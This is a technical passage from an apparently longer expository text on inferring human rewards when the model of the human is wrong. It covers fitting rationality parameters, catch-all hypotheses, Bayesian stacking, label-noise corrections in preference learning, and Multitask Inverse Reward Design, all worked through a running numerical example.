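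In the running example, by contrast, the true reward is on the list and the human model is wrong. The fitted β falls to 0.4, which might count as a warning. But an agent that responded only by summing β out would still favor θ_A.

### Measuring β where the reward is known

When β and the reward are inferred from the same choices, a wrong reward can make a biased person look reasonably competent. Ghosal and colleagues avoid this by measuring β separately. They give the person a known reward to pursue, collect feedback, and choose the β that makes that feedback most probable. The agent then uses this single value, without averaging, to infer unknown rewards.

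In the running example, the prize test can supply the known reward. If the person took the smaller prize 12 times out of 20, the best-fitting β would be 0, since a Boltzmann chooser never favours the worse option. The agent would then ignore the person's choices and stay at 50%. The joint update arrived at 0.4 for the same person because it allowed for the possibility that they wanted A.

Three propositions in the paper explain why too high a β does more harm than too low a one. According to the first, if the person always chooses optimally, the true reward is among those that make the choice most probable, whatever β the agent assumes, so a low β would do little harm. But the proof leaves out the normaliser, so the result is guaranteed only when the normaliser is the same for every reward, as it is for θ_A and θ_B. Suppose A is worth 0.1 more than B, and the agent also considers a reward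 under which A is worth 1 more. At β = 1, a choice of A has probability 0.52 under the true reward and 0.73 under the other, so even a perfect chooser seems to care more about the difference than they do.

The second proposition links a higher β to greater confidence. As β grows without limit, the agent rules out every reward under which the observed choice was not the best available. In the third proposition, the observed choice is a mistake, and the probability that the agent's model gives it under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β rises. For example, if B is worth 1 more than A, the model gives a choice of A a probability of 0.40 at β = 0.4, 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 5.

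The experiments used small grids with coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours and the agent considered 1,000 possible rewards. The researchers fitted β on four randomly chosen known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each. The agent then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward and planned for the average reward under its posterior. When the simulated person followed a Boltzmann model with a low β, the fitted value led to much lower regret than the default of β = 1 and did about as well as knowing the true β.

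They also simulated people with systematic biases who demonstrated the task, and compared the fitted β with the default and with a perfect model of the bias:

| Bias | What the simulated person does | Did fitting β reduce regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Discounts later rewards too heavily | Yes |
| Extremal | Attends to the most intense moment and neglects the rest | Yes |
| Optimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes | No |

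Even where fitting β helped, the agent often did much worse than one that knew the bias. For myopia, the best β was nearly the same whichever reward the person was pursuing, so a value fitted on known rewards carried over to new ones. For optimism, the best β depended on the reward. When optimism was very strong, no combination of reward and β came close to the person's behaviour, and all rewards fitted about equally badly. When myopia was extreme, all rewards fitted about equally well. In both cases the agent had almost no evidence to distinguish the true reward from the others, so a model can fit behaviour well without identifying the reward.

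The value of β also affects which questions an agent should ask. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are the most informative kind of feedback only when β is high. A demonstration is a choice among very many trajectories, and an erratic person usually picks one of the many uninformative ones, whereas a comparison can offer them just two informative ones. In one simulation, the person was poor at demonstrating (β = 0.1), better at stopping the robot (β = 1) and very good at comparing (β = 10), and using the correct values mattered most for choosing the questions. In another, where the default overestimated β for every kind of feedback, the correct values mattered most for interpreting the answers.

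In the user study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The agent inferred one reward at a time, using a β fitted on the other four. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the agent could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. The sample was small and the task was set in a grid. The method also assumes that people can pursue a reward given to them by a researcher as they would their own. Ghosal and colleagues regard this as a simplification and leave open how to estimate β in practice. One option they mention is to sum over the unknown rewards, which would bring back the joint update and its weakness in the running example.

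### Putting the bias on the list

The shared blind spot disappears if one of the models contains the bias. Suppose the agent in the running example adds a third human model, a person with β = 2 who overlooks B 55% of the time, and gives the three models equal priors. After the 12 choices of A and 8 of B, it assigns 54% probability to θ_B, which is true. After 200 choices in the same proportion, the probability is 50%, and more choices between A and B will not change it, because the erratic person who wants A and the inattentive person who wants B are equally likely to choose A.

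An agent at 50% is uncertain, which is much better than being nearly certain of the wrong reward. But the 50% depends on the priors on the models. If the agent had given inattention a prior of 10% and divided the rest between the two Boltzmann models, it would have settled at 18% for θ_B. These priors are guesses, and the prize test can provide evidence to update them. Twenty choices between the prizes, 12 of them for the smaller one, raise the probability of inattention from a third to 83%. After also observing the 20 choices between A and B, the agent is 84% sure of θ_B.

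Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an agent of this kind that allows for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which people divide the value of a reward by one plus a multiple of the delay. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. In the paper's example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and gives in to temptation. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the store. The agent jointly infers what the person values, what they believe about the world, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own temptation, and how noisy their choices are.

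In one test, the agent saw a person choose the donut chain twice and the café once, taking the longer route to the café. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The probability of a café preference rose as the researchers lowered the prior probability of very noisy behaviour, so the conclusion again depends partly on the agent's prior assumptions about people.

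The researchers also asked people to interpret the same behaviour. Of 50 who saw the three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. This is too close to an even split to show that people agree with the agent, but it suggests that they don't simply count choices. In another experiment, 120 people who knew of the person's earlier visits to the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two routes. Evans and colleagues want an alternative to human judgement as the standard for such inferences, because people can also be wrong about each other.

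Listing biases one by one works only for biases that somebody has thought of. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tried to cover many at once by using the fact that people are consistent. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the reward is known, a Boltzmann model expects route B on the fifth day just as strongly as on the first, because it treats each day's deviation as a fresh accident. Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that the person picks a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and that better policies are exponentially more probable:

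P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π. The agent averages over policies and updates on its observations, so after four days it predicts route A for the fifth.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than chance. Their model adapted to each player within a single game of under three minutes, and it predicted moves nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people's games. The reward in the game was known, and they leave reward inference to future work. They point out that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to recover the reward from behaviour.

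In a simplified version of their idea, applied to the running example, each policy is a fixed rate of picking A, and all rates are equally probable before the agent considers the reward. Let J be the average reward per choice and set β = 2. After 20 choices, the agent would be 59% sure of θ_A, and if the person went on picking A 60% of the time, it would never become much more than 60% sure. With more choices the agent would estimate the policy more precisely, but it would still count the whole policy as one decision. The limit depends on how the agent scores a policy. If J were the total reward over ten choices, the limit would be 98%.

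### Which options to assume

A human model also includes a list of the options the person had, and an agent can be unsure of that list too. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend that the agent err towards a short list. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't avoid spilling most of it. If the robot assumes the person could have shown any trajectory, it will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee, because they passed over many trajectories that spill less.

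They prove that if the person is perfectly rational and their choice is on the robot's list, a list that is too long can leave the robot certain of the wrong reward. With a list that is too short, the robot at worst learns nothing. This happens when the list contains only what the person did, because every reward then explains the choice equally well. In the running example, an agent that assumed the person saw only the option they picked would stay at 50%.

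They also prove that longer lists make the robot more confident and shorter lists make it less confident. In Freedman and colleagues' grid simulations, by contrast, lists that were too short typically made the robot overconfident. The proof depends on the human being perfectly rational. With a finite β, adding an option that is nearly as good as the chosen one under the leading reward lowers the probability of the choice under that reward, which can leave the robot less confident.

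Waiting for the person to reveal their options would take too long. If someone with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or flip it over, there is at most a 29% chance that they will flip it even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore have the robot build the list of options itself, from the demonstrations and from simpler or noisier variations on them. The variations spill more coffee than the person did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. They report that the method recovered people's goals better than existing ones in simulations and a user study. But it has its own bias, because it assumes that people are doing as well as they can. If someone meant to pour out a little coffee, the robot might hold the cup level.

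### Stacking

The example with 200 choices showed a general weakness of averaging. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017), averaging is the right method when the true model is on the list. When it isn't, the weights settle on the closest model as data accumulate, just as a posterior settles on the closest hypothesis. An agent that began by hedging between models of the human then stops hedging, even if all of them are wrong.

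The weights can also depend on details of the prior that hardly affect predictions. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose value is probably between −1 and 1. Normal priors with standard deviations of 10 and 100 are both practically flat over that range, but switching from the first to the second cuts the model's weight by about a factor of ten. An agent comparing two human models, each with its own reward weights to fit, could therefore favour one merely because a designer gave it a narrower prior.

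Stacking sets the weights differently. It looks for the mixture of models that best predicts each observation from all the others:

maximise (1/n) Σ ln( Σ w_k P(y_i | y_−i, M_k) )

The outer sum runs over the n observations and the inner sum over the models M_k. The term y_−i stands for all the data except observation i, and the weights w_k must be non-negative and add up to one. Refitting every model n times would take a lot of computation, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once and reweight the results to approximate leaving out each observation. Based on simulations and real data, they recommend stacking over Bayesian averaging when the true model is not on the list. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023), a review, also cites work in which stacking was more robust, and suggests that cross-validation may be why.

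Stacking θ_A and θ_B in the running example, both with β = 2, gives a weight of 63% to θ_A and 37% to θ_B:

| Method | Weight on θ_A after 20 choices | After 200 choices | Predicted rate of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 99.97% | nearly 100% | 88% |
| Stacking | 63% | 63% | 60% |

The stacked prediction matches the person exactly, and the weights stay the same as data accumulate. The 63% is only a weight in a mixture that imitates the person's behaviour, not a probability that they want A. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats the original paper's caveat that a weighted sum of predictions cannot reproduce every way data might arise. In this example, no mixture of the two hypotheses could match a person who picked A 95% of the time.

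*On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) defends stacking by arguing that good prediction is a fundamental goal of statistics and that inferences from a model that predicts badly are hard to trust. Good prediction is not enough for reward inference, because a model of human choices that predicts them better can still give worse estimates of the rewards.

Stacking can use other scoring rules, however. An agent could score its human models on the probability each gives to a reward that the agent already knows. After the 20 choices between prizes, the model with inattention gives the true preference a probability of more than 0.9999, and neither Boltzmann model gives it more than 0.17, so stacking on that score would put all the weight on the model with inattention. An agent would need many tasks with known rewards before relying on the result, because with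 only one, all the weight goes to whichever model happened to do best on it.

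## Keeping a "none of the above" hypothesis and widening when sources conflict

Averaging and stacking divide all of the agent's belief among models that somebody has written down. A residual hypothesis reserves some belief for the case in which none of the listed explanations is right. It enters Bayes' rule as one more term. If R is the residual hypothesis and ρ is its prior, then

P(R | data) = ρ P(data | R) / ( ρ P(data | R) + (1 − ρ) Σ P(data | θ) P(θ) )

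The sum runs over the listed reward hypotheses. θ_A and θ_B each imply a rate at which the person will pick A, and that rate determines P(data | R). "None of the above" implies no rate, so someone has to choose a likelihood for it, and the agent's conclusion depends on that choice.

### The catch-all in philosophy of science

Statisticians debated this point in a 1962 publication, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) partly reprints. Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data, so there are no grounds for making the probabilities of the listed ones add up to one. Savage replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else", which will usually be very improbable. His example was the melting point of californium. A list of temperatures seems to cover every possibility, but californium might turn to gas without melting, or soften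 gradually like glass.

Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know it. Savage had already granted that such probabilities would be particularly vague. Lindley was willing to set aside a small probability ε for unlisted hypotheses and treat every other probability as conditional on the list. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that probabilities conditional on different lists are not comparable. By that argument, an agent's 95% confidence in a reward after considering two candidates is not comparable to 95% confidence after considering two hundred.

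The philosopher Abner Shimony took up the idea in 1970, calling it the catch-all hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, report that he advised against giving it a numerical prior. They agree, and their system leaves both its prior and its likelihood unspecified. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, the agent takes it out of the catch-all, assigns it a prior after the fact, and works out how well it would have predicted the existing evidence.

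In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20% if it does not. All five tests are positive, which makes the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But even in a careless kitchen, the probability of five positives was only 0.0003. She begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. With equal priors on all three hypotheses, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

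Before she thought of the strips, the inspector was in the same position as the agent in the running example. After 12 choices of A in 20, that agent is nearly certain of θ_A, although θ_A fits the choices badly. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that people typically look for a new hypothesis when the evidence is improbable under every listed hypothesis and other possible evidence would have been more probable. Their model does not cover the decision to look for one.

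Leaving a likelihood unspecified protects the agent from false certainty, but the agent learns little. After the 20 choices, it would know that θ_A is about 3,000 times as probable as θ_B, but the probability of θ_A could be anything up to 0.9997. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this consequence and hold that such an agent's beliefs apply only assuming that the truth is on the list.

Leaving the likelihood open also allows explanations that fit the data too well. Michael Lew, a commenter on the Error Statistics page, gives the example of a bent coin tossed ten times and the hypothesis that exactly the observed sequence of heads and tails was bound to occur. In the running example, the equivalent hypothesis is that the person was bound to make exactly those 20 choices. This hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, compared with 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ under θ_A. Even with a prior of one in a million,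 it would end up more than 200 times as probable as θ_A.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, proved that hypotheses of this kind can do lasting damage to an agent's predictions. An ordinary Bayesian agent with the true hypothesis on its list will come to predict as well as that hypothesis does. An agent loses this guarantee if it keeps adding hypotheses and scoring them on old data, because new overfitted hypotheses can keep displacing the true one. Their remedy is to give each new hypothesis the same likelihood on old data as the agent's own predictions had, so that only new data can give it an advantage. The inspector could not then count the five positive tests in favour of contaminated strips. She would have to test more dishes, and each further positive would multiply the odds of contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by five.

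### Supplying the likelihood

An agent that has to act needs a number for P(data | R). The simplest choice is to let R mean that the person chooses at random. The choices then carry no information about the reward, so θ_A and θ_B keep their priors of one half under R. For the 12 choices of A and 8 of B, the likelihoods are 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ under θ_A, 3.0 × 10⁻¹² under θ_B and 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ under R. If R has a prior of 0.05, its probability rises to 0.92. The probability of θ_A is then 0.54, which is half of 0.92 plus nearly all of the remaining 0.08.

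The prior on R matters less as choices accumulate. If the agent had started with R at 0.5%, R would be at 52% after the same 20 choices. After 200 choices at the same rate, R would be practically certain from either starting point.

R can also stand for a person who wants something that is missing from the list. The likelihood might be the same, but R's 0.92 would then count toward neither θ_A nor θ_B, leaving θ_A with 8% and θ_B with 0.003%. A designer therefore has to decide what R implies about the reward as well as about the choices.

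A broad reference distribution is a more flexible option. Suppose that under R the person picks A at some fixed rate, and that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable. The probability of a particular sequence with k choices of A out of n is then

P(data | R) = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

For 12 out of 20 this is 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, somewhat less than under random choice, because R spreads its probability over many rates that did not occur. But R can now match a person who strongly favours A.

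The third option does not need a likelihood for the residual hypothesis, R. The agent runs a posterior predictive check and rejects the whole list of hypotheses if the data are too surprising. The table compares the three options with an agent that has no residual hypothesis. R starts at 5% in both rows that use it, and the check in the last row uses a threshold of 0.01.

| Treatment of "none of the above" | After 12 of 20 choices of A | After 17 of 20 choices of A |
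|---|---|---|
| None | P(θ_A) = 0.9997 | P(θ_A) nearly 1 |
| Random choice | R at 92%, P(θ_A) = 0.54 | R at 0.05%, P(θ_A) = 0.9997 |
| Any rate equally probable | R at 82%, P(θ_A) = 0.59 | R at 2%, P(θ_A) = 0.99 |
| Threshold on fit | Rejects the list (0.0017) | Keeps the list (0.43) |

In the right-hand column, the person prefers B but overlooks it 83% of the time, which is the bias that passed the predictive check earlier. None of the options helps here. R even falls below its initial 5%, because it gains probability only when the listed hypotheses fit badly.

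Under random choice, R gains on θ_A in the long run only if the person picks A less than 72% of the time. This rule is also a threshold on fit, but the number of options sets it instead of the designer. The broad distribution has no such threshold. If the person kept picking A 85% of the time, R would overtake θ_A after about 1,400 choices. The same would happen with someone who really wants A but is slightly less reliable than the agent assumed, with β = 1.7 instead of 2, and the agent would then discard about 1,400 honest choices.

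A threshold avoids the arbitrary likelihood but introduces an arbitrary cut-off, and it gives only a pass or fail when the agent needs a probability. The agent also has to apply it to a summary such as the number of A's, because even a typical sequence under θ_A, with 18 A's in 20, has a probability of only 0.0014. A reply in the discussion on the Error Statistics page similarly objects that rejecting a claim merely because the data were improbable under it would make rejection too easy. With a cut-off of 0.01, a correct human model fails in at most one run in a hundred if the agent checks once, and more often if it checks after every choice.

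When the human model is right, including the residual hypothesis R does little harm. If R is modeled as random choice and someone who wants A picks it in 18 of 20 choices, the probability of R falls from 5% to less than 0.01%. The protection is fragile, however, because any more flexible model on the list can take probability from R. If the agent also allows for β = 0.4, then after 200 choices, 120 of them A, the wrong reward with β = 0.4 fits better than random choice, and the probability of R falls to 0.4%.

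Random choice also poorly describes someone whose reward is missing from the list, particularly when they have many options. A person who shows a robot how to carry a cup picks one trajectory out of thousands. R makes all of them equally probable, so a listed reward that merely confines the person to the best tenth makes each of those trajectories ten times as probable as R does. One purposeful demonstration can therefore make a wrong reward look much better than "none of the above". The robot that Bobu and colleagues tested used situational confidence, with β close to 0 in the role of R, and it made this mistake when a path around the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop.

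### A fixed error rate for each choice

A related model in robust statistics is the contamination model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. It assumes that most observations come from the stated model and that a small fraction ε comes from some other, unspecified distribution. Each choice therefore has a separate chance ε of being bad, and the rest remain good evidence. The residual hypothesis R instead applies to the whole record of choices, so either all of them are informative or none are.

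Preference learning uses a simple form of this. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of pairs of short clips. They adjusted the Boltzmann model for a fixed 10% of random error, which Vitalab's *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), a summary of the work, likens to a person who picks uniformly at random 10% of the time. With two options, the likelihood becomes

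P(A over B | θ) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B)))) + ε/2

With ε = 0.1, no choice has a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95. A single choice can therefore shift the odds between two reward hypotheses by at most a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19, however large the reward difference or β. After one choice of A at β = 10, the agent in the running example would be 99.995% sure of θ_A with the ordinary Boltzmann model and 95% sure with the error rate added.

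Including an error rate ε helps when a person makes a single slip on a high-stakes comparison. Suppose that, at β = 2, five ordinary choices of A have given log-odds of 10 for θ_A. The person then presses the wrong button when choosing between two options whose rewards differ by 10 under θ_A and by 10 in the opposite direction under θ_B. Without an error rate, the slip subtracts 20 from the log-odds and leaves the agent almost certain of θ_B. With ε = 0.1, the five choices contribute 8.4, the slip subtracts 2.9, and the agent remains 99.6% sure of θ_A.

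The cap doesn't carry over to a long record. Three choices in the same direction can shift the odds by 19³, which is nearly 7,000 to 1, and there is no limit to the number of choices. The contrast with the residual hypothesis is clearest in the running example, with β = 2 throughout:

| Choices of A | P(θ_A), no error rate | P(θ_A), 10% random error | P(θ_A), residual at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
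| 12 of 20 | 0.9997 | 0.999 | 0.54 |
| 17 of 20 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.9997 |
| 120 of 200 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.50 |

The error rate reduces the log-odds weight of each choice from 2 to about 1.7. It models the person's inattention as independent errors, although inattention always favours A.

Later methods for training language models build the error rate into the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* does this for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes that each label flips to the opposite answer with a known probability ε below one half. (Random answers 10% of the time correspond to a flip rate of 5%, since half of the random answers are right by luck.) A standard way to undo such flips is to replace the loss L on each label with

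( (1 − ε) L(observed label) − ε L(opposite label) ) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the flips, this equals the loss on the true label. The correction has a price, because dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the noise that remains. *Provably Robust DPO* proves that the gap between the trained policy and the best one is of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) √(d/n)

where d is the number of policy parameters and n is the number of comparisons. At a flip rate of 25% the bound doubles, so it takes four times as many comparisons to restore it. At 45% it takes a hundred times as many.

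Requiring ε to stay below one half rules out the person in the running example. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 2 who prefers B would pick A 12% of the time, so labels would have to flip 63% of the time to produce the observed 60%. A symmetric flip rate also misdescribes someone who errs only when B is better. *RE-PO* criticises the related assumption that all labels are equally reliable, since annotators differ in expertise, receive inconsistent instructions and sometimes make little effort.

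### Why multiplying two sources misleads

A residual hypothesis is more useful when the agent has two kinds of evidence, because each can expose a fault in the other. When the agent pooled 17 choices of A in 20 with five direct answers of B, it stayed almost certain of θ_A. If it instead gives each source its own residual hypothesis with a prior of 5%, the choices favour θ_A by about 3,900 to 1 and the answers favour θ_B by about 320 to 1. The combined odds are 12 to 1, so the agent is 92% sure of θ_A. It still favours the wrong reward, but a few more direct answers would now reverse its belief.

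Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, studied conflicts of this kind. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language will be confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from past choices will be confident that she prefers cake. She may have said she wanted toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one method is confidently wrong, and the researchers want the agent to retreat to a wider distribution without first deciding which method that is.

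When sources conflict, Bayes' rule with conditionally independent sources can make the agent more certain than either source alone would. Every candidate reward is very improbable under at least one source, so the product of the likelihoods is tiny everywhere, but normalizing scales it up until the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose one source puts the value of cake at 10 and the other at 0, each with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior, the combined estimate is 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The agent is 99.5% sure that the value lies between 3 and 7, though each source alone gives that range a probability of about 1 in 740. The standard deviation would also be 0.71 if the sources agreed perfectly, so their disagreement does not lower the agent's confidence.

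Treating sources as constraints carries the same risk. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) represents each kind of feedback by the set of rewards compatible with it. It recommends collecting further feedback so that the agent can keep only the rewards compatible with both the old feedback and the new. This narrows the possibilities when the assumptions about the person behind both sets are right. If either assumption is wrong, the overlap can exclude the true reward or be empty.

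### What a combined distribution should do

Krasheninnikov and colleagues started from the agent's later use of the distribution. The agent acts to earn reward while it can still learn more, so it should also ask useful questions and avoid destroying options that it may later want. They assume rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they ask for four properties:

- The distribution should give weight to every reward that takes each feature's weight from one input or the other. If some weights in each input are corrupt, and the corruption strikes the two inputs independently, the true reward is probably among these mixtures.
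- It should cover intermediate trade-offs. Alice can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. She asked for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. If an hour is worth $1 to her, the $2 flight is best, and at $2 an hour the $6 flight is best, so the agent should keep both in play and ask.
- It should be informative about desirable behaviour. If both inputs would have a household robot use soap on the dishes, the robot should not have to ask about soap.
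- It should be balanced, giving the behaviour that each input leads to about the same probability.

The third property comes in three strengths. The strong version requires that if the inputs lead to the same total on a feature, every reward in the distribution leads to that total too. The medium version applies only when the inputs lead to the same behaviour on all features, and the weak version only when every mixture of the inputs also leads to that behaviour.

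The first and third properties are in tension, because the more the agent trusts what the inputs agree on, the less protection it has if they agree on something wrong.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), blends the behaviour that the two rewards produce instead of blending their weights. It assumes that each input reward produces nearly optimal behaviour for some task in the training environment. To draw one reward from the distribution, the agent

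1. draws a number b between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution;
2. simulates a set of trajectories, each of which comes from an agent pursuing the first input with probability b and the second input otherwise;
3. fits a single reward to the whole set with the maximum causal entropy model, as if one person had produced all of it.

Repeating these steps builds up the distribution. With Alice's two rewards and b = 0.7, about 70% of the simulated trajectories end at one food and 30% at the other. The third step then finds a reward that would produce those proportions if pursued noisily. For the person who chose A 17 times and answered B five times, the inputs would be θ_A and θ_B. If the Beta distribution is symmetric, half of the fitted rewards would favour A and half B.

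The fitting step matches the expected feature totals of the trajectories it receives. Every reward in the MIRD distribution therefore leads to feature totals that are a weighted average of the totals from the two inputs:

φ(θ) = α φ(input 1) + (1 − α) φ(input 2), with α between 0 and 1

This gives the strong version of the informativeness property, since the average of two equal numbers is that number. It also limits the harm, because no reward in the distribution does worse than the worse of the two inputs. The true reward of a behaviour is a weighted sum of its feature totals, so the true reward from pursuing any θ in the distribution is the same weighted average of what the two inputs earn. If cake is worth 4 to Alice and toast 10, every reward in the distribution earns between 4 and 10.

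By the same arithmetic, no inferred reward does better than the better of the two inputs. If Alice wants pasta and neither input leads to pasta, MIRD will not lead to it either. The bound also applies only in the environment where the agent simulated the trajectories, and it assumes that the agent pursues the inferred reward with the same noise level as in the fitting step.

A variant, MIRD-IF (for "independent features"), draws the simulated trajectories from all feature-by-feature mixtures of the two inputs as well as from the inputs themselves. Unlike MIRD, it covers the mixtures and the intermediate trade-offs. But it keeps only the weak version of informativeness, and the argument for the bound no longer applies, because a mixture can produce behaviour outside the range between the inputs. The number of mixtures also doubles with each feature on which the inputs disagree.

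### The cooking gridworld

To compare the methods, Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a small grid in which an agent can turn flour into dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. Pasta uses flour directly. None of these steps is reversible, so making dough rules out pasta from the same flour. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

Q(s, a) − λ E[ max( Q_r(s, do nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0 ) ]

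Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s, and Q_r is the same total under one reward r from its distribution. The second term averages, over the possible rewards, the loss in Q_r compared with doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty applies only when the agent picks its next action, so the agent can start a plan with large effects and stop just before a step that would close off an option.

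In one test, the first input gave cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the second gave toast 3 and cake 0, and both gave pasta 1. In another, both inputs favoured cake. The researchers wrote one by hand with a weight of 1, and an algorithm inferred a weight of about 0.1 for the other from a cake already in the kitchen. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds.

| Method | Rewards in its distribution | Inputs disagree on cake and toast | Both inputs favour cake |
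|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The weighted sum of the inputs only | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
| Gaussian | A normal spread around the midpoint | Keeps the flour | Does not make cake |
| Blends of the inputs | All weighted averages of the two | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| Uniform points | The feature-by-feature mixtures, equally weighted | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| Blends of the mixtures | Weighted averages of those mixtures | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
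| MIRD | Fits to blends of the inputs' behaviour | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Fits to blends of the mixtures' behaviour | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

The third column has two right answers. One of the mixtures gives cake and toast a weight of 0 and pasta a weight of 1. If individual features of the inputs might be corrupt, pasta could be what Alice wants, and the agent should keep the flour. If the inputs are trustworthy about behaviour, she wants either cake or toast, and the agent should make the dough that both need. Krasheninnikov and colleagues score the same test both ways, so no method can pass both times. A designer has to decide how far to trust what the inputs have in common, and can't make that decision from the data alone.

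The Gaussian method fails the easier test because its spread never depends on the inputs, which makes the agent too cautious even when the sources agree. It estimates the value of cake at 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71. This leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the agent doesn't bake one.

A further test varied the balance between the input rewards, with one giving toast a weight of 1 and the other giving cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7, while λ ranged from 0.01 to 5. The agent should make dough and then stop. With the additive method, it always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to favour the input with the larger weight, because they compare the behaviour the rewards lead to rather than the size of the weights. MIRD was steadier than MIRD-IF, because two of MIRD-IF's four mixtures favour toast and only one favours cake. With both methods, the agent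 sometimes did nothing because the fitting step had given dough a negative weight that neither input contained.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD for most uses, MIRD-IF where the true reward must have a good chance of being in the distribution, and the uniform points if the agent only needs to preserve its options. Their evidence comes from one small grid with mostly hand-written rewards. They did not test how well the distributions support asking questions, where they expect intermediate trade-offs to matter most. Each draw from MIRD requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which could take too much computation in a realistic environment. MIRD also starts from two finished rewards, not the evidence behind them, so two hundred careful comparisons count the same as one hasty demonstration unless the designer tilts the Beta distribution towards the source they trust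 more.

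## Falling back to the literal reward

An agent that distrusts its model of the designer can drop the inference and optimise the proxy reward as written. In the notation of inverse reward design, it assigns probability 1 to θ = w, where w denotes the proxy's weights. It then doesn't need a prior, a normaliser, β or a record of the environments in which the designer tested the proxy, so errors in these cannot affect it.

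Most reinforcement learning agents already take the reward literally. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes how designers usually edit the proxy reward by trial and error. This depends on the agent taking each edit at face value. If the agent reinterpreted every edit through its own model of the designer, the designer would struggle to predict what an edit would do, and an error in that model would be harder to spot than a wrong weight in the proxy reward.

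Two proposals come close to a fallback of this kind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written reward as the default and change it where people's comparisons contradict it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a robot use its owner's orders to infer what the owner wants, and go back to following orders when its model of the owner looks wrong.

### When the literal reading is right

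Suppose a robot can reach its target by crossing a patch of lava or by taking a detour of four extra steps, with a penalty of 1 point per extra step. The proxy has no penalty for lava. Under the true reward, the penalty for crossing lava is either 10 points or zero, and the robot initially gives each a probability of one half. If p is the probability that the penalty is 10, the robot loses 10p points on average by crossing and 4 points by taking the detour. The detour is better when p exceeds 0.4.

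If the designer's training environment had no lava, the proxy carries no information about lava, so p stays at 0.5 and the robot takes the detour. The literal reading treats the missing penalty as a weight of zero, so the robot crosses the lava.

Now suppose the designer did test the robot on lava, in a layout like this one, watched it cross and left the reward unchanged. Assume β = 1 and two possible proxies, one with no penalty and one with a penalty large enough to cause the detour. The probability of leaving out the penalty is 0.0025 for a designer who minds lava and 0.98 for one who doesn't. This ratio of about 400 to 1 brings p down to 0.0025, so the inferring robot crosses too.

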